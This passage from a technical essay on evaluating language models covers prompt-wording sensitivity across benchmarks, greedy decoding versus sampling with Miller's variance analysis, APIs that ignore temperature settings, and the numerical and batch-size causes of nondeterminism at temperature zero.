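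In the fair comparison, the judge removed almost all of the instability on ARC-Challenge but left much of it on GPQA-Diamond. The remaining instability may arise because prompts affect the models differently. It may also arise because the four small models score close together on such hard questions, in which case a few changed answers among only 198 questions could reorder the ranking. The published correlations are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

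The multiple-choice results also don't show that evaluators need a language model as the judge, because Hua and colleagues changed two things at once. They read generated text instead of probabilities, and they marked it with a judge instead of a program. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both methods read generated text, and the prompts included solved examples. The program simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the program only counted words shared with the reference answer, and the judge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

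Human markers checked the judge's work. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which the model was either right every time or wrong every time was:

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
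| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

The students and the judge agreed closely on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so a lenient judge does not explain the steadier scores there. The paper cites the table as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. That is fair for ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA-Diamond, whether Gemma 2 was right depended on the template for about half of the questions. With 50 questions, the margin on that figure is about ±14 points, so the effect is substantial even at the low end. An evaluator who needs only the average score can tolerate such changes if they cancel out, but one who needs to know whether the model can answer a particular question cannot.

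### A reasoning model

Epoch AI collected GPQA-Diamond scores for gpt-oss, a reasoning model, with reasoning effort set to high. The scores varied no more than noise would explain. Epoch AI concludes that prompt wording typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, though it had more effect in the past.

That may well be right, but this test could only have detected a large effect. Two independent scores near 77% on 198 questions must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive, because both prompts use the same questions. The test could still have missed a real effect of 3 or 4 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

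The conclusion also does not extend to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. In these tasks, the prompt is part of a scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Models that take images

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested eight open and two proprietary models on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, using 61 zero-shot prompts. Some prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 15%. A program extracted the answer letters. Manual checks on two of the models found that it agreed with a human reading more than 99% of the time, so misread replies can explain very little of the variation for those two.

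Some of the 61 prompts only relabel the options or move the instruction, but others change what the model has to do. One tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and another says there is a 25% chance that the answer is A. The careless-student prompt roughly halved the accuracy of the proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that keeps its score under this prompt has not followed it well, so it is not obviously the better model.

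This complicates the paper's finding that proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts, which Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute to closer instruction-following. But it doesn't fully account for the finding. They sorted the prompts into 15 categories and measured how much scores varied within each. Across all models and categories, the median standard deviation was only 0.78 points, but both proprietary models exceeded it in every category, including those about formatting. The proprietary models also did better when the prompt allowed reasoning and worse when it required only a letter.

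The choice of prompt mattered most for models with similar scores. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest prompt. GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 57.0% when scores were averaged across prompts, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth. On MMStar, another image benchmark, the top four models were the same, in the same order, by both measures, but several lower-ranked models changed places.

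*MYOPIA* tried ten paraphrases of one instruction, without any role-play, and found much larger effects. At a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation across prompts ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-4o on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, to 17 points for Qwen-VL Max on the traffic signs. The individual scores suggest two different causes. On the traffic signs, Qwen-VL Max scored between 45.8% and 47.1% with seven of the prompts, but 5.6%, 11.9% and 17.3% with the other three. On CIFAR-10, it scored between 76.5% and 78.8% with seven prompts and 50–57% with the other three.

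*MYOPIA* attributes the sharpest drops to replies in the wrong format. The prompts asked for a class number, and the harness counted any reply without a readable one as wrong. A model that recognises signs equally well under seven paraphrases probably does not lose that ability under an eighth. Formatting alone seems a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's traffic-sign scores, which were spread fairly evenly from 46% to 71% over the eight prompts with complete results, with no sudden collapse.

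Despite these spreads, the ranking hardly changed. GPT-4o came first, Qwen-VL Max second and LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision third on every traffic-sign prompt with complete results for all three, except the one on which Qwen-VL Max scored 5.6%. On CIFAR-10 the order never changed. The models' scores were far enough apart that even large wording effects rarely changed their order, whereas neighbours in the fragility grid could change places over a point or two.

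### Which findings conflict

The scoring method explains more of the disagreement than how recent the model is. The same older Llama model looked very sensitive to prompt wording under likelihood scoring but fairly steady when a judge scored its answers. Recent models in the fragility grid had very large score spreads when the harness allowed only eight tokens and accepted only an exact pattern. Reasoning before answering may reduce sensitivity further, but the gpt-oss test covered only one model on a small benchmark.

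Sensitivity to prompt wording depends on the task, even with careful marking. With the same templates and human markers, Gemma 2 switched between right and wrong answers on 14% of ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Hard questions leave a model closer to guessing, so a small change in the prompt can change its answer. The comparable figure for the fragility grid is 85%, but that grid shuffled the options, marked answers more strictly and used more than twice as many configurations.

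The results for proprietary models are harder to reconcile. Ismithdeen and colleagues found them more sensitive than open models, but all three proprietary models that Hua and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations of 2 points or less. Prompts that change the task account for some of the difference, and questions about images may account for more, but the two studies have no models or benchmarks in common.

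The effect of switching from letters to digits is also unsettled. Hua and colleagues report that, under conventional scoring, the switch completely reversed the order of their four open models on ARC-Challenge, much as it changed the leader in the fragility grid. With the judge, however, the average correlation across their 12 templates, four of which used digits, was still 0.92. This suggests that much of the reversal in the grid could disappear if the models had room to finish their replies. Rerunning the digit prompts with a larger output budget, and counting unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, would test this directly.

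## What greedy decoding at temperature zero measures

Parupudi and Hua et al. both used greedy decoding in their studies of prompt wording, which probably made individual answers look less stable. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 51% with one template and 49% with another. With greedy decoding, the model is always right with the first template and always wrong with the second. If its answers were sampled from those probabilities instead, it would be right about half the time with either template.

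Greedy decoding measures the share of items on which a model's greedy output is right, which differs from how often the model is right in ordinary use. In ordinary use, the software samples tokens, so the model has some probability of answering each item correctly, and its expected accuracy is the average of those probabilities. For one-token answers, greedy accuracy is the share of items on which the right token is also the most likely one. An evaluator could estimate this share by sampling thousands of answers to each item and grading only the most common one.

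The two quantities can rank models differently. In this invented example, every item has two options:

| | Chance of a right answer | Expected accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on every item | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 90% on four-fifths of the items, 0% on the rest | 72% | 80% |

Suppose model A is more accurate with greedy decoding and model B is more accurate on average when answers are sampled. B is the better choice for someone who samples one answer and acts on it, while A is better for someone who runs the model at temperature zero or takes the most common of many sampled answers. Greedy decoding gives a biased estimate of expected accuracy, and sampling gives an equally biased estimate of how often the correct option is the most likely one.

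### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

When an answer takes more than one token, greedy decoding may not produce the most likely output. It fixes each token before the model has computed anything about the tokens after it, so choosing a slightly more likely first word can lead to a less likely output overall.

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem and can begin with either "First" or "Since". To keep the example small, assume that each beginning leads to only one text per final answer. The table shows the probability of each complete text:

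| First word | Ends in 12 | Ends in 15 | Ends in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" (60%) | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| "Since" (40%) | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Total | 28% | 57% | 15% |

Greedy decoding picks "First" (60%) over "Since" (40%), then picks the most likely continuation, which ends in 12. That complete text has a probability of only 24%. The most likely complete text begins with "Since" and ends in 15, which is also the most likely answer overall. If 15 is correct, the model is right 57% of the time when sampled and never with greedy decoding.

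A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering passes many such forks. Greedy decoding follows only one of a huge number of possible paths, and its answer may differ from the one most other paths reach.

### Miller's argument against turning the temperature down

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to make scores less noisy. He treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample of possible questions. If the benchmark has N items and the model answers each one K times, the variance of the score is

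$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of items, since some are easier for the model than others. The second comes from the randomness of the answers and shrinks as K grows.

Miller's example is a test with one-token, true-or-false answers, where p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one sampled answer per item, the variance per item is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Averaging ten sampled answers per item reduces it to 1/12 + 1/60 = 1/10.

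Greedy decoding removes the second term but triples the first, the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Each item has only two options, so the greedy answer is right whenever p is above 1/2, which is true of half the items. Items that the model would have answered correctly 55% or 95% of the time now all score 1, and those at 45% or 5% all score 0. Scores split evenly between 1 and 0 have a variance of 1/4, and rerunning the benchmark does not reduce it.

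For a benchmark with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, these variances give the following standard errors:

| Method | Variance per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 1/4 | 3.6 points |
| Greedy answer | 1/4 | 3.6 points |
| Average of ten sampled answers | 1/10 | 2.2 points |
| Probability of the right token | 1/12 | 2.1 points |

Miller recommends the method in the last row when the model answers without reasoning first and the evaluator can read its token probabilities. An item earns 0.7 if the right token has a probability of 70%. In all other cases, he recommends sampling each item several times, until the second term is small compared with the first. The evaluator must then calculate the standard error from each item's average score, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Treating ten answers to one question as ten separate questions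 would give a standard error of 1.1 points here instead of 2.2.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Suppose the model is right more often than wrong, and p has the density 2p, so that values near 1 are the most common. Then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \int_0^1 p \cdot 2p\,dp = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{greedy accuracy} = \int_{1/2}^1 2p\,dp = \frac{3}{4}$$

Miller gets the same two figures, 2/3 and 3/4, with p spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. For a weak model whose density is the mirror image, 2(1 − p), expected accuracy is 1/3 and greedy accuracy is 1/4. The strong model leads the weak one by 33 points in expected accuracy and 50 points in greedy accuracy.

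These examples all have two options. With four, greedy decoding can give the right answer even when most sampled answers would be wrong. If the right letter has a probability of 40% and the three wrong letters have 20% each, the model scores 0.4 on average with sampling and 1 with greedy decoding.

An evaluator who can collect only one answer per item loses no meaningful precision by choosing greedy decoding. Miller compares the greedy variance with 1/12, which an evaluator can reach only by sampling very many answers per item or by reading the probabilities, so his figures don't show that a greedy run is less precise than a single sampled run. Any score of ones and zeros with mean m has a variance per item of m(1 − m), however the software picks the tokens. In the example with averages of 2/3 and 3/4, the variance is 2/9 for one sampled answer and 3/16, which is slightly lower, for the greedy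 one. However, the greedy score may be a biased estimate of expected accuracy, and further runs cannot improve it.

### The case for a greedy run

A greedy run needs one answer per item, while averaging ten samples costs ten times as much. Spending that money on repeated answers isn't always sensible. In Miller's example, ten answers per item reduce the variance from 1/4 to 1/10, and so would a benchmark with 2.5 times as many items and one answer to each, at a quarter of the cost. If the evaluator can afford B answers in total, the variance is

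$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{K}{12} + \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

which is smallest when K is 1. Repeated sampling makes more sense when there are no more items to be had, as with GPQA-Diamond.

Greedy decoding also has a clear advantage for an evaluator who cares only about the items in the benchmark, not a larger set of questions. The choice of items then adds no error. In Miller's example, a single sampled run on 198 items would still have a standard error of 2.9 points from the randomness of the answers, while a greedy run would in principle have none. Someone checking a harness can therefore first suspect a change in the software or the prompt if the score moves between two greedy runs.

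In *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) repeated some of their evaluations with three random seeds. The greedy scores did not change. Two comparisons based on single sampled runs had shown differences of less than 2 points, and both changed sign when the researchers repeated the sampling. They now treat any difference below 3 points between single sampled runs as unresolved.

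In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in four versions, and ran every version five times with the temperature set to zero. Akimitsu chose zero so that any variation between runs would come from the models and the services running them, not from sampling added by the evaluator. On average, a model changed its final answer 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five runs. However, some models ignored the temperature setting, so this average includes models running at their defaults as well as models running at zero.

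### How much temperature changes scores

Several studies have found that temperature makes little difference. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options and scored each model by how often it chose the option associated with one side of a cultural value. They tested 11 of the models at a second temperature and report that the ranking did not change. The scenarios have no right answers, so this result applies to the values models express, not their accuracy.

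In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks at a temperature of 1.0. They justify this partly by citing earlier work by Renze and by Blackwell and colleagues that found no statistically significant effect of temperature on problem-solving. They also couldn't have used temperature zero for every model, because several of OpenAI's reasoning models accept only the default of 1.

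Miller's first example predicts that temperature will have little effect on the average score, because expected accuracy and greedy accuracy are both 50% when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single sampled answer and the greedy answer still differ in correctness on a quarter of the items, since the chance of a difference is the smaller of p and 1 − p, but the changes in each direction cancel out. Evidence that the average barely moves is therefore reassuring to someone compiling a leaderboard, but less so to someone who wants to know which questions a model can answer. When p is close to 0 or 1 for almost every item, temperature has little effect on either the average or individual items.

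The largest effect comes from an unusual kind of model. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily in order. The company Radical Numerics made one called RND1 by retraining an ordinary Qwen model. Lu and colleagues tested both models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, using Radical Numerics' own code. The scores are the percentage of problems solved with one attempt:

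| | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| RND1 | 67.1 | 14.6 |
| The Qwen model it came from | 46.1 | 53.1 |

RND1 leads by 21 points when both models sample and trails by 38 when both use greedy decoding. An evaluator who followed the usual practice of setting the temperature to zero for every model would conclude that the conversion had badly damaged the model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that temperature changes the order in which RND1 fills the blanks. The software first fills the positions where the model is most certain, and it divides the scores by the temperature before it measures certainty. A temperature of 0.01 is almost the same as greedy decoding for a left-to-right model, but not for RND1, which scored 21.0% at 0.01 and 9.9% with greedy decoding on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RND1's developers had reported 80.0% with ordinary sampling, though in a different harness.

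The choice between greedy decoding and sampling also affected how a model seemed to improve during training. Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model whose greedy HumanEval score fell from 44.5 to 42.1 between 500 million and 1 billion training tokens. Meanwhile, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten sampled attempts rose from 64.0% to 71.6%. Greedy decoding cannot measure this share, because all ten attempts would be identical.

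Few benchmark comparisons include diffusion models, so RND1's results are poor evidence about the typical leaderboard. The Qwen model is more typical, and it scored 7 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. The difference is substantial, although some of it could be chance because the test had 164 problems.

### Reasoning models and repeated runs

Some developers advise against greedy decoding for models that reason at length. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025, it told users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can worsen answers and cause endless repetition. Google's developer guide for Gemini 3 recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns of similar problems at lower values. Greedy decoding is particularly prone to repetition because a phrase that has just appeared twice is often the most likely to come next. Sampling will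 sometimes pick another token and break the loop, whereas greedy decoding will continue it until the probabilities change or the model reaches its output limit.

An evaluator who follows this advice has to deal with the noise that greedy decoding was meant to remove. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise by running each set-up 30 times. It tested 12 models with direct prompts on six tasks, and separately tested ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures that may call a model many times for one question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best model beat its nearest rival in 88% of paired runs. The best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77%, so running each of those two strategies once would have ranked them the wrong way round almost a quarter of the time.

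Averaging over runs makes the comparison much more reliable. If scores vary normally and independently from run to run, a win rate of 88% means the two models' averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. With ten runs of each, the better model would come out ahead more than 99.9% of the time, and the better strategy about 99% of the time. These figures describe repeated runs on the same questions, so they leave out the error from the choice of questions.

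*ReasonBENCH* also compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three tasks. Average scores hardly changed, and the spread between runs was about as wide at zero as at 0.7. The paper concludes that random token sampling is not enough to explain the spread. This applies less clearly to an ordinary zero-shot evaluation, because some strategies make random choices of their own and one early difference can affect every later call. The services that run the models can also return different outputs at temperature zero, for numerical reasons.

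*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared two methods of training models for mathematical reasoning, typically running each evaluation ten times to reduce the effect of noise on the result. According to Potatmitis and colleagues, the study addressed the concern that rankings of reasoning models can shift with the decoding settings, random seed, prompt format and hardware.

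### Models that cannot run at zero

A growing number of models don't let evaluators set the temperature, but their results can still be stable. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how long a row of identical symbols 205 models could count exactly. On nine of the tested models that lack temperature control, they repeated the part of the test around the length at which each model began to fail. That length varied with a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its value. When they instead repeated whole tests on two models, starting from short rows, the standard deviations were 5% and 12%.

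What happens to a request for temperature zero depends on the model, its settings and the service in between:

| Model and route | Result of setting a temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 through OpenAI, with reasoning effort set to "none" | The setting works |
| GPT-5.4 through OpenAI, at any other reasoning effort | Error |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano through OpenAI | Error |
| GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter | No error and, as far as Akimitsu could tell, no effect |
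| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | No error and no effect |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model through DeepSeek | No error and no effect |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide for developers. Under these rules, an evaluator who wants to use temperature zero has to test GPT-5.4 without its reasoning. For most benchmarks, that is a much bigger change than the one the evaluator was trying to avoid. The same rules apply to token probabilities, so Miller's preferred method is also unavailable when the model reasons.

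An evaluator who gets an error knows that something is wrong, but some requests with an unsupported temperature setting succeed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that a request containing it will still succeed. Akimitsu tested for similar behavior by asking OpenRouter to run GPT-5.5 at a temperature of 1.5, and the model gave a normal answer. One normal answer doesn't prove that the setting had no effect, but Microsoft's documentation for the same family of models lists temperature as unsupported.

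DeepSeek states that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same problem twice with the temperature set to zero. Both runs reached the same correct answer, but the derivations were worded differently and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens.

Evaluators can therefore report in good faith that they ran every model at temperature zero when some models ran at their default temperatures. The harness will have sent a zero with every request and logged no errors. Evaluators can catch some of these cases by asking a model for a random word 20 times. A model running at zero should return nearly the same reply each time, so a wide variety of words would suggest that the service ignored the setting.

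### What "the same decoding" can mean

When some models in a comparison run at temperature zero and others at a fixed default, the evaluator is comparing the greedy accuracy of one group with the expected accuracy of the other. If two copies of the same model were compared this way, with p distributed according to the density 2p, the copy at zero would score 75% and the copy at its default 67%, an 8-point gap between identical models. On hard items, where p is mostly below 1/2, the copy at zero would trail instead. *PetriBench* left the Claude and GPT models at their default and did not claim a uniform temperature it could not achieve.

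When every model runs at a temperature of 1.0, as in Desai and colleagues' study, all the results estimate expected accuracy. The models still aren't equally random, because temperature acts on token scores, whose scale differs between models. In the photosynthesis example, token scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the most likely token a probability of 66.5% at temperature 1. A model that ranks the tokens identically but scores them 4, 2 and 0 picks the same token 86.7% of the time at that temperature, and would need a temperature of 2 to match the first model. Zero is the only setting that means the same thing for every left-to-right model, because doubling all the token scores doesn't change which token is most likely. This is probably the best argument for comparing models at zero, but it only helps if all of them can run at zero.

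A third option is to run each model at its developer's recommended settings. The temperatures then differ, but each score estimates how often the model is right when people use it as intended. This suits a buyer choosing between products better than a researcher studying the models themselves, because the benchmark also measures the developer's choice of settings.

If any model in the comparison cannot run at temperature zero, the most defensible common measure is expected accuracy, estimated from several sampled runs of each model, with each model's temperature stated. Greedy scores can go in a separate column for the models that support them. Lu and colleagues recommend separating sampled and greedy results for diffusion models, and the 7-point difference for the Qwen model suggests that ordinary models' results should be separated too.

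## Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* for five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. They ran each model ten times on the same eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points.

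The wording of the replies changed much more often than the answers did. These are some of the zero-shot results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Questions with the same text in all ten runs | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 7.6% | 96.8% |
| European history | 17.0% | 74.5% |
| Professional accounting | 4.3% | 71.3% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

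The mathematics task had 100 questions. GPT-4o answered 85 of them correctly in at least one run, but only 41 in all ten.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation, because they accessed the models through APIs. One clue was that the results stopped varying when they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations.

### Rounding and the order of addition

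Computers round the result of almost every addition to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add three numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Just above 1, BF16 has no numbers between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives two results:

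$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1$$

In the first order, the small numbers add up to more than half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away when added to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same total in both orders. Order can still change a total in FP32, though, as it does for the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

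A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where every number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. Small programs called kernels compute these sums on the GPU, and each kernel divides up the additions in its own way.

### Server load and batch size

A common explanation for the varying outputs is that GPUs work in parallel. If each of a GPU's many cores adds up part of a sum, the cores may finish in a different order each time. Adding the partial sums in order of arrival would then give slightly different totals.

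In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argued against the explanation that outputs vary because GPUs add rounded partial sums in whatever order parallel work finishes. He quoted a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues. When he multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, even though the calculation involved both rounding and parallel work. Adding partial sums in order of arrival requires a special operation called an atomic add, which a language model normally doesn't use when generating text. Its kernels instead combine the partial sums in a set order, which adds little time.

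Kernels that use atomic adds can give different results from run to run, as the common explanation predicts. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such kernels 50 times on each of 18 combinations of GPU and matrix shape. In 15 of the 18, all 50 results were different. Kernels that added the same partial sums in a fixed order gave the same result every time. Parallel work can therefore cause variation, and the disagreement is about which kernels language models use.

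Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, as a batch. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core calculates whole sums by itself. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. Horace He multiplied one row of a matrix by a second matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 terms, some as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same numbers.

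A server that receives the same set of requests will therefore return the same outputs. But an evaluator controls only some of those requests, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The lengths of their prompts can matter too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts and a server that processes 8,192 tokens at a time. The server would take all of the first prompt and cut the second after 2,192 tokens. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut would come later, which can change the order of addition for the second prompt.

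This account fits what Atil and colleagues found on their own GPUs, where no other users were sending requests. Similarly, in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) tested six models with fixed seeds where possible, and only a small Llama 3 model running on a local computer always gave deterministic results.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

With greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the output only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two runs produced the same text up to a point where the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. From then on, the model was continuing two different texts, so all the later probabilities could differ too.

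Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different 1,000-token completions. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 later diverged from one another.

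In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when a question shares a batch with other questions. They tested four models on four types of GPU, ran each configuration 50 times, and tracked the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was substantial only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

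The softmax function explains this pattern. If there are only two candidate tokens and a rounding error changes the difference between their scores by δ, the probability p of either token changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

When δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. Under greedy decoding, the range of probabilities where a shift can change the output is much narrower than 0.1 to 0.9, since a token that falls from 80% to 75% is still the most likely. Larger shifts matter more when the software samples, but random draws already make sampled outputs vary.

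Near-ties are rare, but long outputs contain many tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the two highest token scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, which means the top token was at most 1.1 times as likely as the next. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed the difference between the two scores by 0.063 in BF16. From their figures, the chance that such a switch changes any given token is about 0.3%. If p is that chance and the output has L tokens, the chance that the two texts differ somewhere is

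$$1-(1-p)^L$$

The chance that two runs diverge is about 3% for ten tokens, 27% for 100 and 96% for 1,000. A single-letter answer is therefore fairly likely to stay the same unless the model is nearly undecided on the question. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens will almost certainly produce a different text. When Cooper and colleagues used this kind of formula to predict how many problems would diverge, they typically predicted about 1.5 times the measured rate.

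### Software that fixes the order

Thinking Machines Lab proposes batch-invariant kernels as a remedy. These add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four equal parts when the GPU has spare cores, and into fewer when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the sum after every 256 tokens, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

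Generating 1,000 short outputs with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. An improved kernel for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with ordinary kernels.

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for running language models, now offer a deterministic mode, but users have to turn it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and says it may reduce speed. vLLM's mode at first required NVIDIA's H100 or newer GPUs, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA GPUs such as the A100 and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and two Qwen models that take images.

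LMSYS tested SGLang's first deterministic release in September 2025. In 50 trials, ordinary kernels produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was 24–55% slower, depending on the attention kernel and text length. That release did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example that uses such a model.

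SGLang's deterministic mode can also make random sampling repeatable. If an evaluator sets the temperature above zero and gives each request a seed, repeating a request with the same seed returns the same answer. An exact rerun therefore does not require greedy decoding, and an evaluator who wants ten different sampled answers per item can reproduce all ten. API users benefit only if the provider has turned on this mode.

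### GPU type, GPU count and number precision

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested how much hardware matters with ordinary kernels. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and with batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. This made 12 configurations, which they repeated in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with more digits of precision) and FP32. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems:

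| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024 (30 problems)** | | | |
| Problems with differing outputs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of response length | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| **MATH500 (500 problems)** | | | |
| Problems with differing outputs | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
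| Average standard deviation of response length | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |

The paper's abstract describes the largest effect on accuracy as "up to 9% variation", but that figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so the full range was wider. Twelve scores with that standard deviation must span at least 17.5 points. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst configurations differed by at least six problems.

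The two models that were not trained to reason at length varied much less than the reasoning models. On AIME 2024 in BF16, their accuracy had a standard deviation below 2 points, and their response lengths had standard deviations of 119 and 211 tokens. Part of the difference in length variation arises because Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

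It's less clear that precision matters much when evaluators sample and average over many runs. Yuan and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7 and attribute the remaining differences between configurations largely to limited precision. For the two reasoning models on AIME 2024, the standard deviation between averages of 64 runs was 0.4 to 0.9 points. Of the three formats, FP32 had the lowest standard deviation for one model and the highest for the other. Random sampling could account for variation of this size. If p is the probability that a model solves a given problem, and p(1 − p) averaged 0.1 over the 30 problems, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

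Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores most of the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its outputs differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

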